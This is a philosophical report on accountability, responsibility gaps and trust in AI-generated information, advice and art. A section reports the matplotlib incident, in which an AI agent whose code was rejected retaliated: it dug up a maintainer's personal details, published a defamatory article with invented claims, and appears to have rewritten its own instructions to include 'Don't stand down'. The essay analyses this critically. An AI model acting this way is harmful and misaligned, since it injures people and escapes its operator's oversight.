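# Accountable Authorship and Trust in AI-Generated Information, Advice and Art

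## Authors, accountability and trust: the terms and the question

Accountable authorship means that a person or organisation takes responsibility for a text, a piece of advice or a work of art, and has to explain it, correct it and bear the consequences if it turns out wrong. Bylines, doctors' signatures, publishers' imprints and the names on scientific papers show who is responsible. Through most of the history of print, readers could assume that a person had written what they were reading, and they could often find out who. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have weakened that assumption. They generate text by predicting one word or word fragment after another, and a company can now publish fluent articles that nobody on its staff has written or read.

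Does trust in AI-generated information, advice and art depend on an identifiable person or organisation that answers for it? The terms need clarifying first, beginning with "author", which covers several jobs.

### Goffman's three roles

In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the ordinary notion of a speaker into three roles. The animator, which he called "the talking machine", produces the sounds. The author selects the sentiments and the words. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, someone "committed to what the words say". A principal acts in some capacity, such as committee chair or company spokesman, and can change that capacity mid-meeting while still composing and speaking every word.

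In ordinary conversation, one person composes the words, utters them and is committed to them, so the word "speaker" causes no confusion. These roles separate when a clerk reads a deposition aloud. They separate further when an interpreter translates a politician's speech, because the interpreter utters the words, a speechwriter may have composed the original, and only the politician is committed to it.

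O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, extend the scheme to writing. They rename Goffman's author the "designer", because in everyday English "author" means both the composer and the principal. They also let several parties share a role. Their example is the historian Rutger Bregman's Reith Lectures, which the BBC commissioned and broadcast in 2025. Bregman told the live audience that one American president had been more openly corrupt than any other, and the BBC, on legal advice, cut the remark from the broadcast. Bregman was the sole principal in the hall, but O'Driscoll and McGreal argue that the BBC became a principal too when it edited the recording, which made it accountable for what its listeners heard. They do not want publishers held accountable for every idea they print, since that would deter publishers from contentious work.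 In scholarship, they would hold the writer accountable for the truth and originality of the claims, and the publisher for the rigour of its procedures.

AI can take over much of the composing, and O'Driscoll and McGreal conclude that a human principal must remain. Their recommendation is for scholarly publishing, where journals can insist on a name. Elsewhere there may be no principal. A ghostwriter or anonymous hack at least had some grasp of the sentences and could, if found, have explained them. When a model does the composing, a text can reach readers without anyone having held a view about its contents.

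### One article, four versions

Suppose a language model drafts an article comparing diets for people with type 2 diabetes, and a lifestyle website publishes it. The article includes the claim that a person who takes insulin can cut carbohydrates sharply without changing the dose. This is false and dangerous, because blood sugar can then fall too low. The same words could reach a reader in four ways.

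| Version | What the reader sees | Who is committed to the words | Whom the reader can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | An article with no name on it | Perhaps the company that runs the website | Whoever reads the site's general mail |
| Signed | The name of an editor who checked the draft | The editor, and the website as publisher | The editor |
| Labelled | A notice that AI generated the article | Unclear; some readers will take the notice as a disclaimer | Whoever reads the site's general mail |
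| Chatbot | An answer in a private conversation | Open to dispute: the AI company, or nobody | The chatbot, or the company's support desk |

The model composed the text in every version, but the signed version still has an accountable author, meaning a person or organisation that must explain, correct and bear the consequences of a published output, whether or not it composed the words. The editor checked the draft but missed the error.

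An accountable author, like Goffman's principal, is committed to what a text says, but must also answer for it afterwards. The writer of an anonymous pamphlet is a principal, yet a reader harmed by the pamphlet has nobody to contact. An accountable author is therefore useful to readers only if it is identifiable, meaning that a reader who wants an explanation or a correction can find and contact it. A printed name is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, because a complaints desk that replies is identifiable without one and a byline can be invented.

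The label on the third version carries information about the composer and none about the principal. A website can label an article and stand behind it, or neglect both. (European disclosure law does connect the two, and in some cases accepts a publisher's responsibility in place of a label.)

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a false sentence comes from a chatbot. No editor checks the sentence before the reader sees it, and no other reader will notice the error and report it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) attributes this difficulty to a mismatch between the chatbot's persona as a counsellor and the statistical next-word predictor that produces its text. It argues that this mismatch can easily lead to a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

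### Answerability

An author's accountability includes answerability, the ability to give reasons for a claim or choice when someone asks. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, distinguishes these reasons from causes. An answerable person explains what seemed to justify the act, while an eyewitness only reports what happened. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, treats answerability as the whole of moral responsibility. On this view, people are responsible for something if they are open, in principle, to demands to justify it. Nobody is responsible for being short, for example, because "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for causes.

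In the diet article, the distinction separates two kinds of explanation that people easily confuse. Engineers might one day give a causal explanation by tracing the insulin sentence to particular training data. The editor can give her reasons, for example that she took the claim for standard advice, or that she misread a line when she checked it against a guideline. If a user asks a chatbot why it made the claim, it will also generate something in the form of a justification, but this is another output of the same process and may have little to do with how it produced the first.

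Philosophers disagree over how much a person must answer for. On accounts like Smith's, a person answers for what reflects her judgements. Kiener goes further and holds that someone who causes a harm she had an obligation to guard against must answer for it even if she was not at fault. Kiener's example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The family may ask the driver what happened, and a driver who shrugged off the question would wrong them again, though they may have no grounds for blame. The answer can be short, and sometimes an acknowledgement or an apology is enough.

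If the editor checked with all reasonable care, she is still answerable on a judgement-based account for her decision to publish and for how she checked. On Kiener's account, she is also answerable to the injured reader for the injury. The notion of an accountable author is closer to Kiener's account here, because an author has a duty to explain and correct an error even when no one has proved negligence.

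### Trust and reliance

Everyday English uses "trust" for brakes, banks and friends alike. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), from which much of the modern philosophy of trust descends, distinguishes trust from reliance. After someone has poisoned goods at the local shop, people may keep buying food there because they have no other shop. They rely on the new security guards, or on the shopkeeper's interest in his profits, but they no longer trust. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but he would not have let them down.

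For Baier the difference lies in good will. To trust someone is to accept that they could harm something one cares about, and to count on their good will not to. Trust, in her words, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes later writers for tending to drop "let down" and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. The category is worth keeping, because an editor who checks honestly and misses the insulin error lets her readers down, while one who signs without reading comes much nearer to betraying them.

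Good will explains trust between friends better than trust in websites. The reader of a diet article knows nothing about the editor's feelings, and critics of Baier have long objected that people trust strangers without presuming any good will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Katherine Hawley instead held that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it. Their motive does not matter, so an editor who checks articles only because she fears a lawsuit can still be trustworthy about checking. In one of Hawley's examples, a partner comes to rely on her for dinner every night. She never took on the task and he knows it, so she does not betray him if she doesn't make dinner. Distrust requires a commitment too. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* describes a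 doctor who suggests another treatment instead of opioids. The patient has no cause for distrust, because the doctor never had a commitment to supply opioids.

This report uses Hawley's distinction between reliance and trust. Relying on something means expecting it to work, while trusting someone also means holding them to a commitment, so that failure is a wrong as well as a fault. This account doesn't fit every case. The philosopher Andrew Kirton describes a sailor who, after his ship sank, trusted the rescuers to break their duty to save officers first, and who felt betrayed when they kept to it. Hawley also allows commitments that are implicit or come with a role, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, her theory may offer little guidance on whether trust is reasonable in such cases. This second problem matters more here because the unsigned diet article is one of those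 cases. A website that offers health information arguably takes on some duty of care over it, but the reader has to guess how much.

Hawley doubted that a reader can trust a company at all. She thought that people could explain most anger at organisations as anger at their members or at wider social structures, and that an organisation's statements come out of internal mechanisms rather than being freely chosen. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts much of her point about anger but argues that organisations do choose their words. Residents who suspect a factory of polluting the water can test the discharge themselves, read the evidence the firm has filed with the regulator, or take the firm at its word. Only by taking its word do they expose themselves to statements that the firm has chosen, perhaps in order to mislead. People often have little alternative to taking an organisation's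 word. Few readers of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports, for example, have the time or training to go through the evidence cited in them. Bennett has the stronger argument where publishers are concerned. A publisher that promises to correct errors on its website has made a commitment that it can keep or break, whether or not it makes sense to resent a corporation.

A language model is in a different position. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the view that we can trust, in the full moral sense, only agents who can take responsibility for what they do. On this view, scientists can rely on AI applications but cannot trust them, and the reliance is blind because nobody can fully follow how the applications reach their results. Relying on older instruments was acceptable so long as somebody trustworthy understood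 the device and took responsibility for it. Some accounts of trust are "thinner". Philip Nickel's, which Koskinen cites, allows people to trust a machine if they believe that it is worth relying on and that they are entitled to rely on it. The dispute is partly about what the word "trust" means, but the fuller notion is the useful one here because it draws attention to whether anybody has wronged the reader when the insulin advice fails.

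### Three questions that come apart

Koskinen also separates felt trust from justified reliance. A climber may feel something very like trust in a rope; whether the climber has good grounds for depending on it is another matter. A similar separation, with accuracy added, yields three questions about accountable authorship:

- Do people in fact trust accountable sources more?
- Do they have better reason to?
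- Does accountability make outputs more accurate?

Experiments on readers can settle the question of fact. The question of reasons is largely philosophical, and the question of accuracy requires comparing error rates with and without someone who stands to lose from a mistake.

All four versions in the diet example contain the same false sentence, so they are equally inaccurate. If readers believe the signed version more readily than the labelled one, the byline has raised their trust without making the text more accurate. If those readers know that editors catch most errors in the drafts they sign, their trust is justified even though this sentence is false, because they have evidence that readers of an unsigned page lack.

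If the editor signs forty drafts a day and reads none of them, the articles are no better than unsigned ones, but readers who cannot see this go on trusting her. A reader harmed by one of the articles still has a named person who owes an explanation and a correction, and who may owe compensation. That is a reason to prefer signed articles even when their claims are no more likely to be true.

The answers can also differ in the other direction. A website that fears lawsuits might pay a dietitian to check every unsigned article. The articles would become more accurate, but readers, seeing no name, might trust the site no more than before. Or an unsupervised chatbot might make fewer errors about diets than the editor does. A reader who wanted only true beliefs would then seem to have good reason to rely on the chatbot, even though nobody would be accountable if it failed. Sparrow et al. (2025)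 would disagree, because they argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's statements give no reason for belief until a person accepts responsibility for them.

### Information, advice and art

The website's article is information: general claims, true or false, that a reader can compare with other sources. Information becomes advice when a user tells a chatbot about her insulin and asks what she should eat. Advice concerns one person's situation and quickly leads to action. Kiener opens with a case in which Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, encouraged a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. A claim that is true of most people can be bad advice for the person who asked, so an adviser has to find out what the question leaves out. The person who asks also gives the adviser some discretion. Baier describes trust as entrusting, in which one person lets another look after something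 she values, within limits. In her example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has good will but has still overstepped. Health advice therefore seems to require more than a publisher who will print a correction.

Art often makes no claim that could be false in the way the insulin sentence is. O'Driscoll and McGreal regard accountability as largely irrelevant to folklore and popular songs, but essential to scholarship, where other research and public policy build on what a paper reports. This is broadly right about error, but it overlooks other reasons for accountability in art. A song can defame someone, and a painting can copy another painter's work. Audiences may also care whose experience a poem expresses, which concerns Goffman's composer as much as his principal. An editor who checks and signs an AI-drafted article on diets gives readers much of what they need from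 an author. A poet who checks and signs an AI-drafted poem takes just as much responsibility for it, but some readers will still feel that it lacks an author.

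## How responsibility for an AI output can go missing

An editor who signs a machine's draft accepts responsibility for it, but Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that some machines cause harms for which nobody is responsible. His paper *The responsibility gap* named the problem, and later writers still define their positions in relation to it. His examples are Mars rovers, lifts and medical scanners, so the argument may not fully apply to articles and chatbots.

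### Matthias's argument

The argument starts from the widely accepted condition that a person is responsible for what she does only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives based on them.

With ordinary machines, somebody can usually predict and control what the machine does. The manufacturer's manual describes how the device will behave, so the operator can predict the results and accepts responsibility by switching it on. Someone who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Less control brings less responsibility. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

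Matthias argues that learning machines make such cases common. Some high-rise buildings have lifts that adapt to traffic. If a conference takes over the 34th floor for a week, the system should learn to leave empty lifts waiting there, and stop once the delegates have gone. It learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it works. Suppose a lift leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great expense. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually approach the shortest possible average wait, but it could not have predicted or prevented this delay, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly hold the manufacturer responsible. The building's manager, who merely switched the system on, had no more control over the delay.

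Two further premises rule out the obvious solutions. The first is that people often cannot supervise the machine, because it works too fast, has more information than its supervisor, or is used where there is no expert, such as in a rural clinic that uses software to look for lung cancer cells. The second is that society will not give such machines up. Society therefore needs new moral and legal ways to deal with harms that nobody had enough control to answer for.

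Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lifts if its manual failed to warn buyers of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but his critics have based much of their case on similar points.

Three years later the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote *The Testimony Gap*, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. If a weapon that picks its own targets does something that would be a war crime, its programmers could not have predicted the decision and its commander did not make it. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Matthias thought it unrealistic to do without learning machines, but Sparrow proposed banning autonomous weapons. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the philosophical literature, treats the ban as one of the less common responses, an attempt to avoid the conditions that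 produce gaps.

### More than one thing can be missing

"Responsibility" covers several relations between people, and a machine can disturb one without disturbing the others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only a culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. They add a moral accountability gap, in which people lose the ability to explain their conduct to one another, and a public accountability gap, in which citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Their fourth, the active responsibility gap, can arise before any harm occurs, when people who design or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm or lack the skill or will to do so.

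One kind of responsibility gap can occur without the others. A doctor who uses diagnostic software, for example, may have chosen a good system and used it properly, so nobody can blame her for a wrong result, but still be unable to explain to a patient how she reached the diagnosis.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning is the main cause. Bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before neural networks, because many people each contributed a little to a bad result. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Automated driving involves still more parties: a driver, a car maker, a software firm, a machine-learning supplier, the other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that license and regulate them all. After a crash, each may be able to say truthfully that they could not have foreseen it. Victims' complaints then go unanswered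 and they are less likely to get compensation, while people who can count on an excuse have less reason to be careful.

*Responsibility Gaps* objects to grouping all this under one name. Software that explains its decisions, for instance, might improve public accountability but do nothing for a victim who needs redress. The objection is fair, and it also applies to published text. A reader may need someone to blame, someone to contact or someone who understands the material, and may get one without the others.

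### Accidents, negligence and known risks

Many philosophers doubt that there is a culpability gap at all. *Responsibility Gaps* reports a useful test for one from Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer. It must seem fitting to hold somebody to account for the harm to some degree, and there must be no person or combination of people whom it is fitting to hold to account to that degree. The survey lists the three among those who deny that gaps exist, at least in some fields, and their test helps explain why. A pure accident fails the first condition. When a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, the owner may want somebody to blame, but nobody thinks that somebody must be responsible. Negligence fails the second condition because the negligent person can be blamed, and a risk that somebody knowingly ran fails it for the same reason.

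Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply that some failures are accidents. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI, provided that designers make failures as rare as the technology allows and that both the risk to each individual and the total risk are as low as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this comes close to begging the question. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has yet settled what it means for a system whose behaviour emerges from training and from the actions of several firms. The dispute about responsibility gaps is partly about that standard.

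Peter Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage", arguing that harms from AI trace back to the recklessness or malice of developers and users. Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility takes several forms. Where blame is out of place, people can still ask for reasons, and giving them may be all the situation demands. Kiener, whose lorry driver must answer to the family without being at fault, goes furthest and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility.

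The dispute is about how specifically someone must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Matthias argues that statistical knowledge does not help decide who is responsible, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee against error. He seems to dismiss such knowledge too quickly. A man who drives with worn brakes cannot say at which bend he will crash, but he can foresee a crash, and that is enough to make him responsible for it. The same holds for the website that published the false advice about insulin. Language models partly support Matthias's argument, because nobody can reliably tell from a model's parameters what it will assert, and the publisher could not have predicted that particular sentence. But the publisher knew that models produce false sentences and that false sentences about insulin can injure people, so it chose to run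 that risk when it published the draft unread.

Matthias's other premises also apply less well to publishing than to lifts. He considers having an expert check each of the cancer software's diagnoses and accept responsibility for them, but rejects the idea because the software exists for clinics without experts. A website can usually wait a day for a dietitian to check an article. Society would also lose little by going without articles that nobody had time to read before publication. A chatbot is more like the lift, because it answers too many people too quickly for anyone to check each reply, and its users would object to losing it. But the company still chooses which subjects the chatbot may discuss and which warnings to attach.

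Some cases remain difficult, such as when an editor checks with all reasonable care and still misses the error. On the accident reply, nobody is culpable and no responsibility is missing, which an injured reader may find hard to accept. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace such disagreements to an older one about the reactive attitudes, which are responses such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible means deserving resentment, the reader has nobody to hold responsible, though on Kiener's broader view the editor still owes her an answer.

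### When the organisation answers

An organisation can be responsible for a decision that none of its members supports. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of a three-person committee that will cut pay to fund safety measures only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. Each member says no to a different question. Every question passes by two votes to one, so the firm cuts pay, although each member on reflection opposes the cut. Employees who feel wronged cannot blame any individual, and Pettit concludes that the company itself must be able to bear responsibility. An AI-drafted article can come about in a similar way. One employee chose the topic, a contractor supplied the model and another employee scheduled publication, and none of them formed an opinion on the insulin sentence.

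List, Pettit's collaborator, develops the parallel in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), arguing that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives. He tentatively suggests that AI systems, like companies, might under certain conditions qualify as responsible agents themselves. Until they do, he argues, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only where somebody has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, a reply to List, argues that a requirement for moral AI is too onerous, and that transferring liability closes a responsibility gap only if ordinary standards of group responsibility already justify holding the accepting party liable, in which case AI needs no special rule.

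The reply seems right for publishers. A company that profits from a website and decides what appears on it can fairly be held liable for the content, whether or not AI produced it. The company can explain, print a correction and pay damages, which is most of what an accountable author has to do. But it cannot suffer punishment as a person can, and an apology from a chief executive who joined after the event may seem insincere.

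Some philosophers think that a person can also take responsibility afterwards for a harm she did not culpably cause. Kiener defends a version of this view, drawing on David Enoch. Enoch himself believes that nobody can choose to be blameworthy, so on his view taking responsibility would not close any gap in blame. That may matter less to the injured reader than it does in theory, provided that whoever takes responsibility explains what happened and pays compensation.

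### Three failures in published outputs

Once a false or harmful output is public, a reader who wants somebody to answer for it can fail for three reasons: nobody is responsible, the reader cannot find the person who is, or a named person cannot explain the content. Each problem needs a different solution.

When nobody is responsible for an AI output, a person or organisation can fix this by accepting the duties of an accountable author, preferably before publication. A website can state that it stands behind everything it publishes, including text a model drafted. A chatbot company can do the same for its system's answers, or stop the system from answering questions where the company will not take responsibility for the answers. Courts have started to make some of these decisions for the companies. Identifying the people involved would not help, since each would have an excuse. Such gaps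 in responsibility are probably rarer in publishing than the philosophical literature suggests, because few publishers have the excuses that Matthias gives his lift manufacturer.

When nobody can find the person responsible for an AI output, readers need a working way to trace the output to that person. The operator of an anonymous website, for example, is already responsible for it, so new duties or more philosophy about blame would not help the reader. An incident in early 2026 shows how much can depend on being able to trace an output to a person.

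### The matplotlib case

Matplotlib is a charting library for the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain it, and users download it about 130 million times a month. One of the volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, described the incident in a series of blog posts. In the first, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he wrote that the project had been receiving so much poor AI-generated code that it required a human to stand behind every new contribution and show that they understood it.

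In February an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. The account belonged to an AI agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install at home. Shambaugh closed the request, partly because of the rule about human involvement. He later explained that the project had also set the task aside for beginners. He had spent longer writing it up than making the change would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it, and that effort would be wasted on an AI agent. The maintainers afterwards decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the code from anyone.

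The agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions and looked for personal information about him online. It published an article that accused him of prejudice against AI and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition. It invented some of the details. In a second post, it drew lessons from the episode, including that contributors should fight back. The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online and the account kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its article.

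Shambaugh had no doubt that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible, but he could not find out whose computer it ran on. OpenClaw requires no registration, and Moltbook, a social network for such agents, needed only an unverified X account. No AI company was running the agent or could switch it off.

The operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and described supervising it in messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and did not explain why the agent had kept running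 for six days afterwards.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. His best evidence that the agent acted without direction was a record of activity that ran day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* expressed more doubt, calling Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and pointing out that much of the activity on Moltbook had clearly come from people.

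The uncertainty affects how much blame the operator deserves, but someone is to blame in every version. An operator who ordered the attack is guilty of it, and so is a human who posed as an AI. An operator who told an unsupervised agent to handle criticism by itself, and let it publish, was negligent. The version closest to Matthias's lift is the one in which the agent rewrote its own instructions. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file that the agent can edit, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added. But the operator chose to run software that worked this way, and could have checked the file.

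A comment from the agent's account argued the opposite, that an operator bears less responsibility than an employer, because an employer can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can only add a note to the agent's instructions. But an operator can also shut the agent down. Shambaugh asked the operator to do this, and the account soon went quiet.

The operator came forward, but nobody has been able to hold them accountable. Shambaugh's account does not name them, and he withheld the clues he had found about their location because he did not want a witch hunt. He could not check the explanation they gave him, and they faced no visible consequences.

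The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the affair with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. He noticed, and the site withdrew the article and admitted what had happened. The reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh thought the site's statement was too vague about the reason for the retraction, but he regarded the episode as an example of the system working, because more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be angry with and why. Of the two publications that contained AI-generated falsehoods about him, only the article had an identifiable publisher with a reputation to lose.

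Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable, make the ownership of agents traceable and require platforms to enforce both. Tracing the operator through AI companies would not have been enough here, because the operator had switched between models from several providers so that none of them saw everything the agent did. A platform that hosts agents is better placed to identify operators, since it could hold their contact details privately and pass on complaints without ending anonymous publishing. This would not cover agents that publish on their operators' own websites.

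### A name without control

Matplotlib's rule also covers contributors who can be identified but cannot explain what they submit. Before agents began to submit code by themselves, the project's trouble came from people who pasted in AI output. These people had accounts and could reply to questions, but their replies were of little use if they did not understand the code. By requiring a human who understands the contribution, the project tries to exclude them as well as contributors who cannot be traced.

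This has to be fixed before publication. The signer needs the competence and time to judge the text, and it helps to keep a record of the sources she checked. If she cannot explain a claim when a reader asks, she should get the explanation from someone who can, or withdraw the claim. Organisations can make this harder than necessary. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's reporting on American welfare systems, in which private contractors could not or would not explain their software's mistakes. Officials who depend on such a contractor can have their names on a decision without being better informed about it than the person it affects.

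A nominal signer is also a convenient person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Matthias wanted to avoid this injustice when he warned against holding people responsible for machines they could not control. Blaming the operator can look like a solution to the responsibility gap because it identifies someone to hold responsible.

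The editor who signs forty drafts a day is largely at fault if she took on the work and skipped the reading to save effort. If her employer set the quota and would have replaced her for missing it, she is in the crumple zone, because most of the responsibility belongs to the employer and her signature hides that. The Ars Technica reporter seems to be a different case, since comparing the quotations with Shambaugh's post was an ordinary part of his job. A fair test is whether the person could have noticed the error and had the authority to stop publication.

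Blame can also shift to the machine. An article on AIhub warns that citing a system's "autonomous nature" to explain a failure draws scrutiny away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and deployed it. A company that blames its model avoids questions about its own decisions, as does one that blames its most junior editor.

Even a signer with real control over an AI output may risk more blame than she can earn credit. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues have argued that generative AI creates this imbalance because credit depends partly on skill and effort, so a person who gets a fine article from a short prompt can claim little. They argue that she can still be blamed for faults she ought to have prevented, and she ought to have checked the article however little work it took to produce. Their argument concerns what users deserve, and readers may assign credit and blame differently,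 especially in art, where the achievement is often what matters.

If readers do judge this way, an editor who signs AI-drafted articles gets little praise for the accurate ones and full blame for the rest. She could earn more credit by doing more of the work, such as finding the sources and rewriting the draft. She could also leave her name off, but then readers would have no named person to ask about the article.

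## Whether a claim needs a responsible speaker to be a reason for belief

If an editor leaves her name off an article, its readers lose someone to question. Whether they also lose a reason to believe the article depends on what justifies believing other people's reports, which philosophers call testimony. Most of what people know about insulin comes from testimony, as does their knowledge of their own date of birth.

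### Assurance and reliability

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend the assurance view, which holds that a person who tells someone something gives her word that it is true and accepts responsibility for its truth. Her acceptance of responsibility is itself the listener's reason to believe her. Moran builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's contrast between a photograph and a drawing. A photograph of a woman flirting with a neighbour gives her husband reason for suspicion even if he finds it on the pavement. A drawing of the same scene gives him no such reason unless somebody made it to tell him something, since anyone can draw anything. For Moran, words are like the drawing. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust, which is why a friend may take offence when someone checks what she told them.

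Jennifer Lackey focuses instead on whether the speaker's statement is reliably true. Her account belongs with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In one of her examples, a creationist teacher gives accurate lessons on evolution because she thinks she has a duty to teach the accepted science. Her pupils learn about evolution from her even though she does not believe what she teaches.

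Lackey's objection to the assurance view is that eavesdroppers can have as good a reason to believe a claim as the people it is addressed to. Suppose a pharmacist tells a customer that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, and another shopper overhears. The pharmacist has given the shopper no assurance, yet the shopper seems to have as good a reason as the customer to believe the claim. Moran accepts that a speaker's word gives a reason for belief only if she is knowledgeable and trustworthy. Lackey replies that those conditions then fully explain the reason, and the relationship between speaker and listener adds nothing. She seems to be right about belief, since the assurance gave the customer no better evidence. But if the pharmacist was wrong, the assurance entitles the customer to complain that he told her so, and the shopper can hardly do that.

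On Lackey's reliabilist account, a chatbot's answer is not testimony. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) quotes her view that people acquire testimonial beliefs from persons, who have intentions, goals and motives. Lackey also requires listeners to have some positive reason of their own for accepting what they hear. Reliabilism still allows a chatbot's answer to justify a belief in another way, as a gauge does.

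### The testimony gap, step by step

Sparrow and Flenady's *The Testimony Gap* is closer to the assurance view and takes it further than Moran did. It relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making a claim is an action that binds the speaker. Someone who says that a pipe is copper must accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is aluminium, give reasons to anyone who disagrees, and act on the claim. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run. The child does not grasp what the words commit her to, so she cannot really mean them.

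The argument has five steps:

1. To assert something is to make a commitment for which others can hold the speaker responsible.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for its outputs.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. An output that is not testimony gives, by itself, no reason for belief.
5. So a machine's output can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

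Sparrow and Flenady's own defence of the second premise is that remorse and punishment make sense only for beings whose faces and bodies can show the difference between real and pretended feeling. The argument does not depend on this defence, because most philosophers who write about AI reject machine responsibility on other grounds. Sparrow and Flenady also remark that ChatGPT can trace the links between "red" and "coloured" but cannot stop at a red light or answer for failing to. The point about stopping is out of date, since driverless cars stop at red lights and the agent in the matplotlib affair acted on what it wrote, but AI systems still cannot answer for their failures.

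Sparrow and Flenady argue that people overlook the gap because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually tested a machine and vouched for its results before anyone else relies on it. The person who vouches need not be able to explain everything inside the machine, but she must have some way of telling whether it is working properly, and enough standing among her peers that they accept her judgement. If someone disputes an output and she can only reply that the machine produced it, she has given an excuse rather than the justification she owed. A community can also later decide that it was wrong to accept a machine's results, much as a court can overturn a precedent, so Sparrow and Flenady describe the gap as "only plastered over".

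The weak point is the fourth step. Sparrow and Flenady infer it from the third with the word "correspondingly", as though it needed no separate argument. They also discuss an example from Brandom that counts against it. A parrot has learned to reliably squawk "That is red" in front of red things. Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as she could from a photocell, but not that she can treat the parrot as having made a claim, from which further claims follow and which it must defend. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like the squawks.

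If so, AI outputs do give reasons for belief. A parrot's squawk that comes almost only when something red is present is good evidence of something red. The fourth step is therefore true only if "no reason" means "no reason of the kind that testimony gives", and the conclusion is limited in the same way. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that whoever draws the inference accepts responsibility for it. That is correct, but the responsible person may be the reader herself, who has watched the parrot and drawn her own conclusion. Everyone is responsible for their own inferences in this sense, and this responsibility gives her no accountable author and nobody else to ask when the parrot is wrong.

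### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, agree that current systems cannot make assertions, but their argument does not rely on a premise about moral responsibility. They hold that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text does not meet the first requirement. A model further trained to give correct answers may meet the first, but it does not meet the second.

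Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, say that sanctioning on this account requires listeners to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and a loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. People keep track of how accurate chatbots are, and training on human ratings arguably makes a chatbot sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is good or bad for a current chatbot. They compare it to a thermometer that has a button for users to press after a wrong reading, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. The thermometer responds to criticism, but nobody would say that its users had punished it.

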